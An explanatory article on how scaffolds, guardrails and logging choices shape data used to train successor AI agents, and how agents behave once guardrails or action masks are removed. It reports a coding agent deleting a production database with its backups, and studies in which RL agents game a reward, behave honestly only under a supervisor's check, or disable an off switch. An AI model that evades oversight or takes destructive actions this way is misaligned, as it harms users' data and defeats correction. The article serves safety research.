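# Training AI agents on logs shaped by scaffolding, and what happens when the scaffolding is removed

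## How agents are deployed, logged and used to train their successors

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and continues it. An LLM agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. It reads a request, asks for a file or issues a command, reads the result, and continues until it finishes the task or runs out of time. A coding agent, for example, finds a bug in a program, edits the code and runs the tests. Other software decides which text reaches the model, carries out its commands, stops some of them, and starts again after a failure.

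Companies that run agents keep logs of what the agents do, and some train their next models on those logs. The logs show what the model and the surrounding software did together, but training changes only the model. The new model may therefore work well, or safely, only with similar software around it.

### The agent and its scaffold

In this research, the *policy* is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. The *scaffold* is everything around the model in deployment, including prompts, tools, memory, retries, guardrails and filters. Papers on coding agents usually call it a harness. A *trajectory* is the record of one attempt at a task, covering what the agent saw, what it did and how the attempt ended. A *deployment log* stores the trajectories of agents working for real users. A *successor* is a later model trained on an earlier model's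 deployment log.

An agent's scores and logs depend on its scaffold as well as its model. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, changed one instruction in an agent's prompts so that the agent would stop and report when it ran into difficulty. A small script then resumed the conversation with a reminder of the goal. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player must discover, the mean score rose by between 1.37 and 7.29 percentage points across four combinations of model and reasoning effort, with no change to the models' weights. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, ran one model inside three coding scaffolds before training it. The model repaired 64.0% of the software faults in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified inside OpenHands SDK, 62.4% inside Claude Code and 57.2% inside OpenCode.

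### A coding agent and a database table

For example, a coding agent might maintain the software of an online shop. When asked to tidy up the database, it occasionally proposes deleting the table of customer orders. A guardrail, the part of the scaffold that blocks or replaces an action before it takes effect, stops the command and returns an error message. The scaffold also allows retries after a failure, and on the next attempt the agent usually finds a harmless way to do the job.

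Suppose the agent proposes the deletion in 20 of 1,000 sessions, completes the task after a retry in 18 of those, and completes the task in all of the other 980. The outcomes show 998 completed tasks and no lost tables, even though the policy chose the deletion in 2% of sessions. They also don't show what the agent would have done after a deletion went through, because none did.

The numbers in the shop example are invented, but the hazard is real. In April 2026 a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, together with all its backups. A 30-hour outage followed, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026) reported that Crane,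 of PocketOS, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. The hosting provider's interface let one call wipe a storage volume and its backups with no confirmation step, so there was no equivalent of the shop's guardrail. OpenAI had already listed data destruction among the risks of coding agents in its system card for GPT-5-Codex. It had addressed such risks partly by training the model and partly by sandboxing the product, but only the effects of training remain when the model's weights are used elsewhere.

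### What each part of the scaffold adds to the log or keeps out of it

At every step the scaffold composes the *context*, the text that the model reads before it acts. This includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's request, descriptions of the tools, and as much of the earlier session as fits. When a session grows too long, many scaffolds replace the older part with a summary (compaction). The stored transcript may then differ from what the model read at a given moment. Context also leads to good behaviour in the log that the policy might not show unprompted. If the shop's system prompt forbids deleting tables, that instruction may be the reason some of the 980 quiet sessions were quiet.

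Some of the text in a log comes from model calls that the scaffold makes on its own, not from the agent's work on the task. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Train What You Deploy*, describe KCoder, a production coding agent whose scaffold makes such calls to summarise the session, update its memory and start sub-agents. A program that passively records the traffic stores all of these calls as if the policy had chosen them during the task. Their remedy is a training mode that turns the background calls off.

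*Tools* are functions that the model can call, such as a file search or a command line. Their results are added to the log, including failures unrelated to the quality of the model's choice. These failures can affect what the model learns. In *Learning on the job*, Feng (2026) reported a training run in which network problems made about 10% of tool calls fail. The model's responses grew steadily shorter because each further call was another chance to fail, even though the reward didn't penalize length.

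A tool can also do work that then appears to be the policy's own. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) noticed that their coding agent ran fewer tests as training went on, despite reminders. A second model, tasked with improving the scaffold, then modified the tool that prepares a finished code change so that it ran the related tests automatically. After that, the trajectories contained test results that the policy had not requested. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) describe an extreme case in *Bittensor Agent Arenas as a Trajectory Primitive*, for which they collected trajectories from shopping agents built by many competing teams. In much of the data, the surrounding Python program made the tool calls, and the language model only classified or commented. They excluded those trajectories from training.

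Guardrails and *human approval* block some of an agent's actions, so the consequences of those actions never appear in the log. OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent Codex describes two such layers: a sandbox mode that limits what the agent can technically do, and an approval policy that determines when it must ask a person first. When a person refuses a command, the log records the refusal. Depending on how the developer built the log, it may also contain the agent's proposal, whatever replaced it, or both.

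When a task is retried, a log that stores only the last attempt makes a success on the third try look like a success on the first. Storing every attempt shows how often the agent fails at first. Finally, a *log filter* determines which trajectories are used for training. Du and colleagues write their filter as a weight $w(\tau)$ that is 1 for a valid trajectory $\tau$ and 0 for one that an infrastructure fault spoiled. This is a sensible precaution, but any such filter also changes what the successor learns.

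### Two ways to train on a log

Supervised fine-tuning uses the log as a set of worked examples. For each recorded step, the trainer gives the successor the context and adjusts its weights to make the recorded action more probable. The successor learns to imitate the recorded actions regardless of why they were taken. Suppose the shop's log contains the harmless command from a second attempt. The successor learns to issue that command in the recorded context. If that context includes the guardrail's error message, the successor learns what to do after a block, but much less about what to do when nothing has been blocked.

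In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader assigns a reward (for example, 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail), and the trainer makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less probable. A common variant, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), runs a group of attempts at the same task. Attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ receives the advantage $(r_i - \bar{r})/\mathrm{std}(r)$, which is how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. If all attempts succeed or all fail, the advantages are zero and the group's rewards don't change the model.

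GRPO needs several attempts from the same starting point, which deployment rarely allows. Feng gives the example of a recorded customer-support conversation. The recording shows how the customer reacted to the agent's reply, but rerunning the conversation can't show how the same customer would have reacted to a different one.

Training data are *on-policy* when the model being trained produced them, and *off-policy* when another model did. A successor that learns from its predecessor's stored log learns off-policy. Its own choices lead it into situations the predecessor seldom reached, where the log offers little guidance. This is a case of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it meets in use. Simulated training can also cause distribution shift. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano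 explained that the company's coding model can sometimes tell a simulated computer from a real one, and behaves differently in training than in production.

However, the scaffold can still shape on-policy data. "On-policy" means only that the data came from the weights being trained, so a guardrail may have influenced every trajectory even when a model learns from its own most recent ones.

### A joint record and an update to one part

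The notation of Du and colleagues makes this precise. Let $s_t$ be the state of the task at step $t$: the files, the database, the conversation so far. The scaffold $H$ turns this state into a context, $c_t = H(s_t)$. The policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, draws an action $a_t$ from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c_t)$. The scaffold then executes, alters or blocks the action, and a new state $s_{t+1}$ follows. For a given starting state, the probability of a whole trajectory $\tau$ is

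$$P(\tau \mid \theta, H) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid H(s_t)) \; P_H(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The log is a sample from this joint distribution, minus whatever the developer filters out. Training adjusts $\theta$, which appears only in the factor $\pi_\theta$. Du and colleagues explicitly treat the scaffold as part of the environment and train only on the tokens (pieces of text) that the policy produced. Training does not update $H$, but $H$ shapes every context on which the update depends and every state that follows.

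Reinforcement learning inside a scaffold is a sound way to improve the agent deployed in it. Let $J(\theta, H)$ be the average reward of weights $\theta$ inside scaffold $H$. Training inside $H$ raises $J(\theta, H)$, which is what a company wants if it will keep using $H$. Li and colleagues go further and criticize the usual practice of training in a simplified loop, because the policy then adapts to a scaffold that is not used in production. A problem arises when the successor, with weights $\theta'$, runs in a different scaffold $H'$. Its *scaffold dependence* is the performance it loses with the change, $J(\theta', H) - J(\theta', H')$. One can define the same quantity for safety by counting deleted tables instead of rewards.

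Replacing $H$ with $H'$ changes the contexts the policy receives, so it may choose differently. It also changes the consequences of the policy's actions, even if the policy chooses exactly as before. If the shop's successor still proposes the deletion in 2% of sessions and the guardrail is gone, 2% of sessions end with a lost table, even if the learning had no flaw. Whether training on the log raises or lowers that 2% depends on what the log recorded when the guardrail blocked the deletion.

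### Who trains on deployment data

Cursor has published the most detailed account. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on live use. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, turns the users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights, tests the new version for regressions and releases it. A cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits survived in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, but they come from real users, whose behavior is hard to simulate. Cursor trained an earlier model, Tab, which suggests edits while a programmer types, in a similar loop, with each round of release and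 data collection taking 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor reported that the resulting version made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Training of this kind removes the mismatch between simulation and Cursor's product, but not a mismatch with other companies' products. Some developers now deliberately train models for a particular scaffold. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a model, trained jointly with SpaceXAI, that learned to understand the Grok Bot harness.

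Since April 24, 2026, under terms announced on March 25, GitHub has trained models on interaction data from the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans of its assistant Copilot unless the user opts out. The data can include suggestions the user accepted or modified, the code around the cursor, file names and ratings. GitHub had already trained on the interactions of Microsoft employees and saw acceptance rates rise in several languages. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) excludes code that is only stored in a private repository, but says that prompts and snippets from work inside one may be used.

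The large laboratories have similar rules. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) lets users of its consumer plans choose whether their chats and their sessions with the coding agent Claude Code may be used to train future models. If they agree, Anthropic keeps the data for up to five years. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* permits training on individuals' use of ChatGPT and Codex unless they opt out, with a separate control for the full environments in which Codex works. Both policies permit training, but neither company explains there how much of the material it trains on, or whether it uses the material for imitation or for rewards.

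By default, both laboratories exclude data from business customers and from their APIs from training. The sessions available for training therefore come mainly from the laboratories' own applications, with their own prompts, tools and guardrails. Customers who call the model from their own software contribute almost nothing to the training logs, although they will also use the successor.

Papers that mine production logs describe them as poor training data. Bansal and colleagues call such logs unjudged, unbalanced and dominated by whichever policy is currently deployed. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem at Tencent Cloud, where a model completes code for programmers. The system waits until the programmer has moved on, then uses the code now in the gap, rather than the model's first suggestion, as the basis for the training target. Another language model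 trims that code to a suitable length, and the system trains the completion model to produce the result on its first attempt. Users' acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The programmer in effect helps write the training data, so the successor learns from work that its predecessor could not do.

### How a scaffold goes missing

In the simplest case, a customer sends text to the model through a bare API and receives text back. The customer doesn't get any guardrails or retries that the developer built into its own application, and has to build new ones if they are needed.

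Many business customers build their own scaffolds. Feng describes companies that want a model for their existing workflow and may not share the scaffold's source code. The model then has to work with unfamiliar tools, which can considerably reduce its performance. When Tang and colleagues kept a trained model's weights fixed but removed the tools and automatic feedback that had developed alongside it, its success rate fell by up to 7.7 percentage points.

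Operators remove retries for a more ordinary reason, which is to save money. Each further attempt uses computing time, and in Rodionov's experiments the better game scores came with a higher token-based cost. Cutting the limit from three attempts to one lowers the bill, but the agent can no longer try again when its first attempt fails.

Guardrails can fail even when nobody turns them off. A rule that checks for the command to delete a table will miss a script that empties it row by row. People also switch protections off, sometimes for good reasons. Li and colleagues ran their training sessions in the agent's most permissive mode, with no approval prompts, and relied on isolated virtual machines and limits on time and turns to contain any damage. An operator may also remove a guardrail because the log contains no accidents. In the shop's case, the log would contain 1,000 sessions without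 a lost table, but in 20 of them the guardrail would have prevented the loss.

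## Which action the log records when a guardrail steps in

When a guardrail blocks a command, the action the model proposed differs from the one that took effect. A developer can log either, both or neither. Depending on that choice, a successor trained on the log can learn to avoid the dangerous command or to repeat it.

### One blocked command, four logs

Suppose the online shop's agent has run 5,000 sessions. In 200 of them it reaches a tempting state, where deleting the table of orders looks like the quickest way to finish the job. The model proposes the deletion in 100 of these (2% of all sessions, as before) and asks the user what to do in the other 100. The guardrail now works by substitution. It stops each deletion and asks the user the same question instead, so all 200 sessions end well.

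The successor learns from the log by imitation. Training looks for the weights that minimize $-\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid c_i)$, summed over the recorded actions $a_i$ and their contexts $c_i$. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the minimum lies at

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid c) = \frac{N(a, c)}{N(c)},$$

the share of times that the log shows action $a$ in context $c$. An *ideal imitator* reaches this minimum. It reproduces the frequencies in the log, whether they came from the model or from the guardrail.

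An *executed-action log* stores only what took effect. It contains 200 questions and no deletions, so the ideal imitator proposes a deletion 0% of the time. The successor has learned the guardrail's rule and is safer than its predecessor, even without the guardrail. However, nobody reading this log could tell that the predecessor ever proposed a deletion. Language models also often write out their reasoning before they issue a command. If the developer replaces the command but leaves the reasoning, 100 of the examples contain a plan to delete the table followed by a question, and the successor learns to write the plan as well.

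A *proposed-action log* stores the model's own command next to the outcome of the session. It contains 100 proposed deletions, each followed by an intact table and a finished task. A model that imitates this log perfectly proposes deletion 50% of the time. Keeping only the successful sessions doesn't change this, because every session succeeded. Outcome-based rewards don't help either, because proposing a deletion received the same reward as asking a question.

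A *pruned log* leaves out every session in which the guardrail stepped in. The remaining 100 sessions in the tempting state contain only questions, so the imitator again proposes deletion 0% of the time. But pruning also removes the hard cases. Suppose the model mostly proposed deletion when the table had a name like "orders_old" and asked when the name was "orders". The pruned log then has few or no examples of the confusing name. The successor's behavior with such a table depends on its earlier training and on how well it generalizes from the easy cases.

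A *full log* keeps the proposal, the guardrail's message and the question that followed. An imitator trained on it learns to propose the deletion and to ask after being blocked. Half of its first proposals in the tempting state are still deletions. Without the guardrail, those proposals delete the table, and no block message appears to prompt the question.

The developer can avoid this by leaving the tokens of the blocked proposal out of the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. The successor still reads the proposal as context for the next step, but training doesn't make the proposal more likely. The successor then learns its first proposals from the 100 sessions in which the model asked unprompted, and the share of deletions falls to 0%. The developer has to exclude these tokens deliberately. Training only on the policy's own tokens, as Du and colleagues do, would train the successor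 on the deletion but not on the correction, because the policy wrote the deletion and the guardrail wrote the question.

Real guardrails also miss some deletions. If a share $p$ of the sessions in the tempting state contain a proposed deletion, and the guardrail catches a share $g$ of those, deletions make up $p(1-g)$ of the executed-action log. They make up a larger share of the pruned log, $p(1-g)/(1-pg)$, because pruning removes the corrected sessions and keeps the missed ones. The table shows results for $p = 0.5$ when the guardrail catches every deletion and when it catches 90%.

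| Log | What it holds for a blocked deletion | Deletions among first proposals, all caught | Deletions among first proposals, 90% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed-action | The question, as if the model had asked it | 0% | 5% |
| Proposed-action | The deletion, with the outcome of the question | 50% | 50% |
| Pruned | Nothing | 0% | 9% |
| Full, with every action in the loss | Deletion, block message, question | 50% | 50% |
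| Full, with blocked proposals left out of the loss | The same | 0% | 9% |

A developer who stores the full log can produce any of the others from it at training time, whereas one who stores only the executed actions can't recover what the model proposed. Storing the full log is therefore safer, provided that whoever trains the successor knows they must choose which version to use.

### Algorithms that ignore the guardrail and algorithms that adapt to it

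So far the successor has learned only by imitation. When it learns from rewards, the result also depends on the learning algorithm. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) works out the result for several standard algorithms.

Langlois and Everitt start from the Markov decision process (MDP), the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P_S(s' \mid s, a)$ of moving from state $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$, a reward $R(s, a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In an MDP, the action the policy chooses is always the one executed. A *modified-action Markov decision process* removes this restriction by adding a function, $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that action $a$ is executed in state $s$ when the policy is $\pi$. They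 call $\pi$ the virtual policy. The executed actions follow the empirical policy, $\dot\pi(a \mid s) = P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$.

In the shop's tempting state, $\pi(\text{delete} \mid s) = 0.5$ while $\dot\pi(\text{delete} \mid s) = 0$. An ideal imitator trained on the log of proposed actions learns $\pi$, and one trained on the log of executed actions learns $\dot\pi$. Since $P_A$ depends on the whole policy, the model also covers a supervisor who checks what the agent would do in another situation before letting it act in this one.

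Three of the algorithms keep a table of estimates $Q(s, a)$ of the total discounted reward expected after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, they move the estimate for the executed action towards $R + \gamma Q(s', a')$, the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state. They differ in which next action $a'$ they use to value the next state. Evolution strategies try variations of a whole policy and move towards those that receive more reward, without keeping a table of estimates.

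| Algorithm | Next action used in the update | What it learns or aims at | Response to modified actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The one with the highest estimate | The best policy for the MDP without modifications | Ignores them |
| Virtual Sarsa | One drawn from the policy itself | The same | Ignores them |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one executed next | A policy that plans around later modifications, where such a solution exists | Ignores them now, allows for them later |
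| Evolution strategies | None | The highest reward with the modifications in place | Adapts fully |

Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, but it reaches the same result as Q-learning, which is off-policy. This contradicts a suggestion Leike and colleagues had made after earlier experiments, that the dividing line runs between on-policy and off-policy learning.

Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms on a task that an agent could do in simulation or in reality, either honestly or by exploiting a flaw in the reward. Doing the task honestly earned 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earned 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acted in reality, a supervisor checked what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real attempt and the agent lost 3 points.

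Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose reality, tried to exploit the flaw, were caught repeatedly, and earned close to −3. Empirical Sarsa moved to the simulation, where nobody intervened, and exploited the flaw there. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which was to behave honestly in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Each algorithm gave the same result in all 100 of its training runs. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low scores, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. An agent that adapts to a guardrail may learn either to respect it or to get past it.

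Ignoring modifications isn't always desirable, though. In a second test, a supervisor could interrupt the agent unless it first disabled its off switch. In a third, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its actions became random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies did the opposite.

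Langlois and Everitt propose solving the whisky problem by changing what the agent records. If it stores the action it chose, before the modification, then the randomness becomes part of how the environment responds, and Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learn to avoid the drink. This works only if the modification depends on what the policy would do in the current state, so it wouldn't work for the supervisor who checks the simulation.

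For the shop, the same change to the log is harmful. If the log stores the proposed deletion, the guardrail becomes part of the environment, where deleting the table does no harm. Storing the executed action causes a different problem. The convergence proofs for Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa require the agent to *execute* every action in every state repeatedly, and a guardrail that catches every deletion breaks this condition. No entry in the executed-action log updates $Q(s, \text{delete})$, so the estimate keeps its initial value. If that value was high, Q-learning keeps preferring deletion indefinitely, whereas an imitator trained on the same log would never propose it.

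GRPO, described in the previous section, is a policy-gradient method, meaning it adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. None of these results covers that family, but Langlois and Everitt ran one small test of REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient algorithm. The agent chose among three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, and the modification made whichever action it favoured most the least likely to be executed. Evolution strategies learned to favour the worst action and earned 0.55 on average. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa ignored the modification, always chose the best action and earned −0.46. REINFORCE divided its choices almost evenly between the two better actions and earned even less, −0.54. Langlois and Everitt left the explanation to future work. It is therefore risky to assume that a policy-gradient method will either ignore a guardrail or adapt to it sensibly.

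### The same choice in safe control

Engineers who train drones and robots face this problem too. Their guardrail is a *safety filter*, a program that uses a model of the machine's physics to check each command and replace unsafe ones with safe ones. The learning algorithm stores the state, action, next state and reward for each step, so the engineer has to decide which action to record. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) calls the policy's command *uncertified* and the filter's output *certified*. It explains that on-policy algorithms must store the uncertified action, because they can learn only from actions the current policy chose. Off-policy algorithms can store either one, and storing the certified action amounts to treating the filter as an expert to learn from.

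*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compares four versions of the tuple. Let $a$ be the proposed action and $\tilde a$ the safe action that replaced it.

- The *naive* tuple is $(s, a, s', r(s, \tilde a))$, the proposed action with the safe action's outcome. It matches the proposed-action log.
- The *adaption penalty* tuple is the same, but subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the filter had to step in.
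- The *safe action* tuple is $(s, \tilde a, s', r(s, \tilde a))$, which matches the executed-action log.
- The fourth option, *both*, trains on the adaption penalty tuple and the safe action tuple whenever the policy proposes something unsafe.

They also wrote down the environment that the naive tuple describes. For a safe action, nothing changes. For an unsafe one, the transition probabilities and the reward are those of its replacement, averaged over the possible replacements if there are several. In the shop there is only one, so

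$$P(s' \mid s, \text{delete}) = P(s' \mid s, \text{ask}), \qquad r(s, \text{delete}) = r(s, \text{ask}).$$

In this log, deleting the table appears to have the same effect as asking the user. No amount of additional data of the same kind would correct that error.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this effect *action aliasing*. They studied filters that replace an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. Many unsafe commands lead to the same replacement and so get the same reward, however far they were from being safe. The estimated value therefore doesn't change in the direction that leads back to safety, and training has no gradient to follow. In their example of a simulated quadrotor (a four-rotor drone), the policy settled on an unsafe command and never reached the safe set. The shop's guardrail aliases actions even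 more crudely, because it replaces a proposal to delete one table and a proposal to wipe the whole database with the same question to the user.

Treating the filter as part of the policy instead of part of the environment doesn't avoid this problem, because it doesn't restore the missing information. Markgraf and colleagues proved that the best achievable reward is the same under both views. For a family of algorithms with randomized policies, the individual updates are also identical. For deterministic policies the updates differ, and when no remedy was applied, action aliasing did more damage with the filter as part of the policy.

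A penalty restores some of it. Krasowski and colleagues tested the tuples on a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, using five learning setups with ten random seeds each. On the quadrotor, the adaption penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, whether the filter chose the nearest safe action or a random one. The safe action tuple helped with the nearest safe action and hurt with the random replacement. The harm was clear in PPO, an on-policy algorithm. They attribute this to the replacement often being an action the policy would hardly ever have chosen. A guardrail that replaces a deletion with a question also changes the action a lot, so storing only the executed action probably suits imitation better than on-policy reinforcement learning. These were small control problems with small networks, so the ranking may not carry over to language models.

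The size of the penalty also matters. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues subtracted $\alpha \lVert u_{\text{uncert}} - u_{\text{cert}} \rVert^2$ from the reward, where $u_{\text{uncert}}$ and $u_{\text{cert}}$ are the proposed and safe commands, so larger corrections reduced the reward more. A simulated drone had to follow a figure of eight, with a maximum score of 250. With the filter in place at test time, the best agent trained with it scored 214.1, at $\alpha = 1$. At $\alpha = 100$ the score fell to 202.4, little better than the 200.2 of an agent trained without the filter or any penalty. They also warn that an agent may come to depend on the filter, and the weakly penalized agents failed badly without it.

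The distance between deleting a table and asking a question has no obvious measure, so a coding agent's penalty would probably be a fixed amount per block. In the experiments of Krasowski and colleagues, even a constant penalty improved training. GRPO also makes the penalty's exact size less important. Suppose a trainer can run the shop's task eight times, and the model proposes deletion in four runs and asks in the other four. Every run succeeds and earns 1, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. If the trainer subtracts a penalty $h$ from the reward of each blocked run, the average reward becomes $1 - h/2$ and the standard deviation $h/2$. Each run that asks then has an advantage of +1, and each run that proposes deletion has an advantage of −1. This holds for any $h$ above zero, as long as the rewards don't differ for other reasons.

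The penalty also has a weakness, because it depends on the guardrail detecting the action. If a script gets past the rule, the agent receives no penalty unless the grader checks the table afterwards.

### Asthma, pneumonia and missing care

An older case from medicine shows what can happen when the record leaves out the intervention altogether. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. To the researchers' surprise, one of the learning systems produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

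The pattern in the data was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than the general population. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. A model that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent these patients home without the care that had kept their death rate low.

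AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk by Caruana, adds further likely causes. Asthma patients probably pay closer attention to their breathing and see a doctor sooner. The "care" missing from the data therefore included several things, some of which happened before the patient reached the hospital.

In the shop, the tempting state corresponds to asthma, a lost table to death, and the guardrail's intervention to intensive care. Suppose that other mistakes destroyed a table in 5 of the 4,800 ordinary sessions. Because none of the 200 sessions in the tempting state lost a table, a model trained to predict lost tables from the state alone would rate that state as safer than average. An operator who used these predictions to decide where to keep guardrails would remove the guardrail from the tempting state, the only place that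 needed it.

The researchers considered several repairs, two of which closely resemble ways of handling the logs. One was to retrain without the asthma patients, just as the pruned log leaves out blocked sessions. Another was to record every asthma patient as a death, to reflect the care they had received, which is like counting each blocked deletion as a lost table. Caruana and colleagues object that this second repair confuses care with death. The objection also applies to guardrails, because some blocked commands would have been harmless, such as one deleting a leftover test copy of a table.

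The project could have fixed the asthma rule. Its neural networks were the most accurate models, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients because nobody could tell what similar patterns they had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received more aggressive treatment. Later work by Caruana and colleagues supported this concern. Using data on 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died, they trained a model whose terms people can read one by one. It learned the asthma pattern again. It also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, and they suspected the same cause. A large language model is much harder to read, so a developer who corrects the log for one known guardrail may still pass on the effects of others.

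Some of the protection around an agent is also harder to see in its log than a guardrail. This includes the system prompt, human approval, and the wording of the request, which an experienced user may have chosen to steer the agent away from the orders table. A guardrail runs as code and can write an entry each time it acts, but a carefully worded request looks like any other. Hospitals usually can't ethically withhold treatment to find out how ill a patient would have become, but developers can run the equivalent test on an agent. They can copy the shop's database into a sandbox, recreate the state that led to the attempted deletion, and let the deletion go through.

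## Agents trained behind a guardrail and run without it

Researchers have trained game-playing agents behind a guardrail, then removed it and measured what changed. This literature usually calls the guardrail a *shield*. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. A *post-shield* lets the agent choose an action and replaces it if it is too risky, as the shop's guardrail does. A *pre-shield* works out beforehand which actions are safe enough in the current state and lets the agent choose only among those.

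A pre-shield avoids the question of which action to log, because the action the agent chooses is always the one that takes effect. But it doesn't teach the agent to avoid the forbidden action either.

### Why the preference survives training

A policy network gives each action $a_i$ a raw score $l_i$, called a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a_i) = \frac{\exp(l_i)}{\sum_j \exp(l_j)}$$

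A pre-shield usually works by *action masking*. Before the softmax, it replaces the score of every forbidden action with a large negative number, such as $-10^8$, so that practically all the probability goes to the permitted actions.

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, work through an example with four actions. All four scores are 1, so each action has a probability of 0.25. The agent picks the first action and receives a reward of 1. The policy gradient, which is the direction in which training moves the scores, is then $1 - \pi(a_i)$ for the chosen action and $-\pi(a_i)$ for each of the others:

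$$(0.75,\; -0.25,\; -0.25,\; -0.25)$$

Now suppose a mask forbids the third action. The other three have a probability of one third each, and the gradient becomes

$$(0.67,\; -0.33,\; 0,\; -0.33)$$

The mask replaces the forbidden action's score with a constant, so changing the score would not affect what the agent does, and its gradient is exactly zero. Huang and Ontañón prove that the gradient computed this way is a correct policy gradient for the masked policy. Training therefore improves the agent's behavior with the mask on and leaves the forbidden action's score unchanged.

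Suppose the trainer adds this gradient to the scores once and then removes the mask. The forbidden action now has a probability of 23%, whereas the same update without a mask would have brought it down to 17%. It is also more likely than either of the two permitted actions the agent didn't choose, which are at 16% each.

In the shop's tempting state, a mask would completely preserve the model's preference. Without the mask, the model deletes the table or asks the user with a probability of 50% each. If the mask rules out deletion, asking has a probability of 1, and its gradient is $1 - 1 = 0$. Neither score changes, however long training lasts, so the probability of deletion returns to 50% when the mask is removed. In a real network, the same weights produce the scores in every state, so training on other states can raise or lower the score for deletion as a side effect.

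Huang and Ontañón also tried a variant that draws actions with the mask but computes the update without it. The forbidden action then gets a gradient of −0.25, so training does make it less likely. These agents scored about as well as the normally masked ones, but their policies changed much more abruptly between updates. On the largest map, they needed almost half of their training time to master the task, while the normally masked agents needed 18%. Huang and Ontañón didn't run these agents with the mask off.

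### Taking the mask away

The normally trained agents were also tested with the mask removed. They played µRTS, a stripped-down strategy game, in which they had to harvest resources within 200 time steps. At each step, the agent chooses a unit on the map and gives it an order. Usually only two units can take orders, so the share of valid choices shrinks as the map grows. The mask ruled out invalid units and attack targets. Other agents trained without a mask and received a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid choice. The table shows average returns over four training runs.

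| Map | Share of units that are valid | Return with the mask | Return after removing it | Best penalty-trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 12.5% | 40 | 33.5 | 40 |
| 10 × 10 | 2% | 40 | 25.9 | 0.5 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.8% | 40 | 17.3 | 1 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.3% | 40 | 17.4 | 0.5 |

Map size made no difference to the agents' return while the mask was on. After the mask was removed, they kept 84% of their return on the smallest map and about 43% on the two largest. On the 16 × 16 map, they chose an invalid unit 165 times per game without the mask.

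Huang and Ontañón considered this fairly good news because the agents still behaved usefully and, on the three larger maps, did far better than the penalty-trained agents, which hardly ever found a reward. However, an invalid choice in µRTS only wastes a turn, while a single forbidden action in the shop can destroy the table. An agent that keeps 84% of its return could still be too dangerous to run there.

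Performance fell much more steeply in a newer test. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) trained masked agents on Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. When they took the true masks away, the return of their strongest type of agent fell from 45.6 to −0.9. In MiniHack, where the agent has to open doors along a corridor, it fell from 1.0 to 0.3. The fall in µRTS may have been smaller partly because Huang and Ontañón masked only two of the eight components of each action, so their agents had to learn the rest of the rules themselves.

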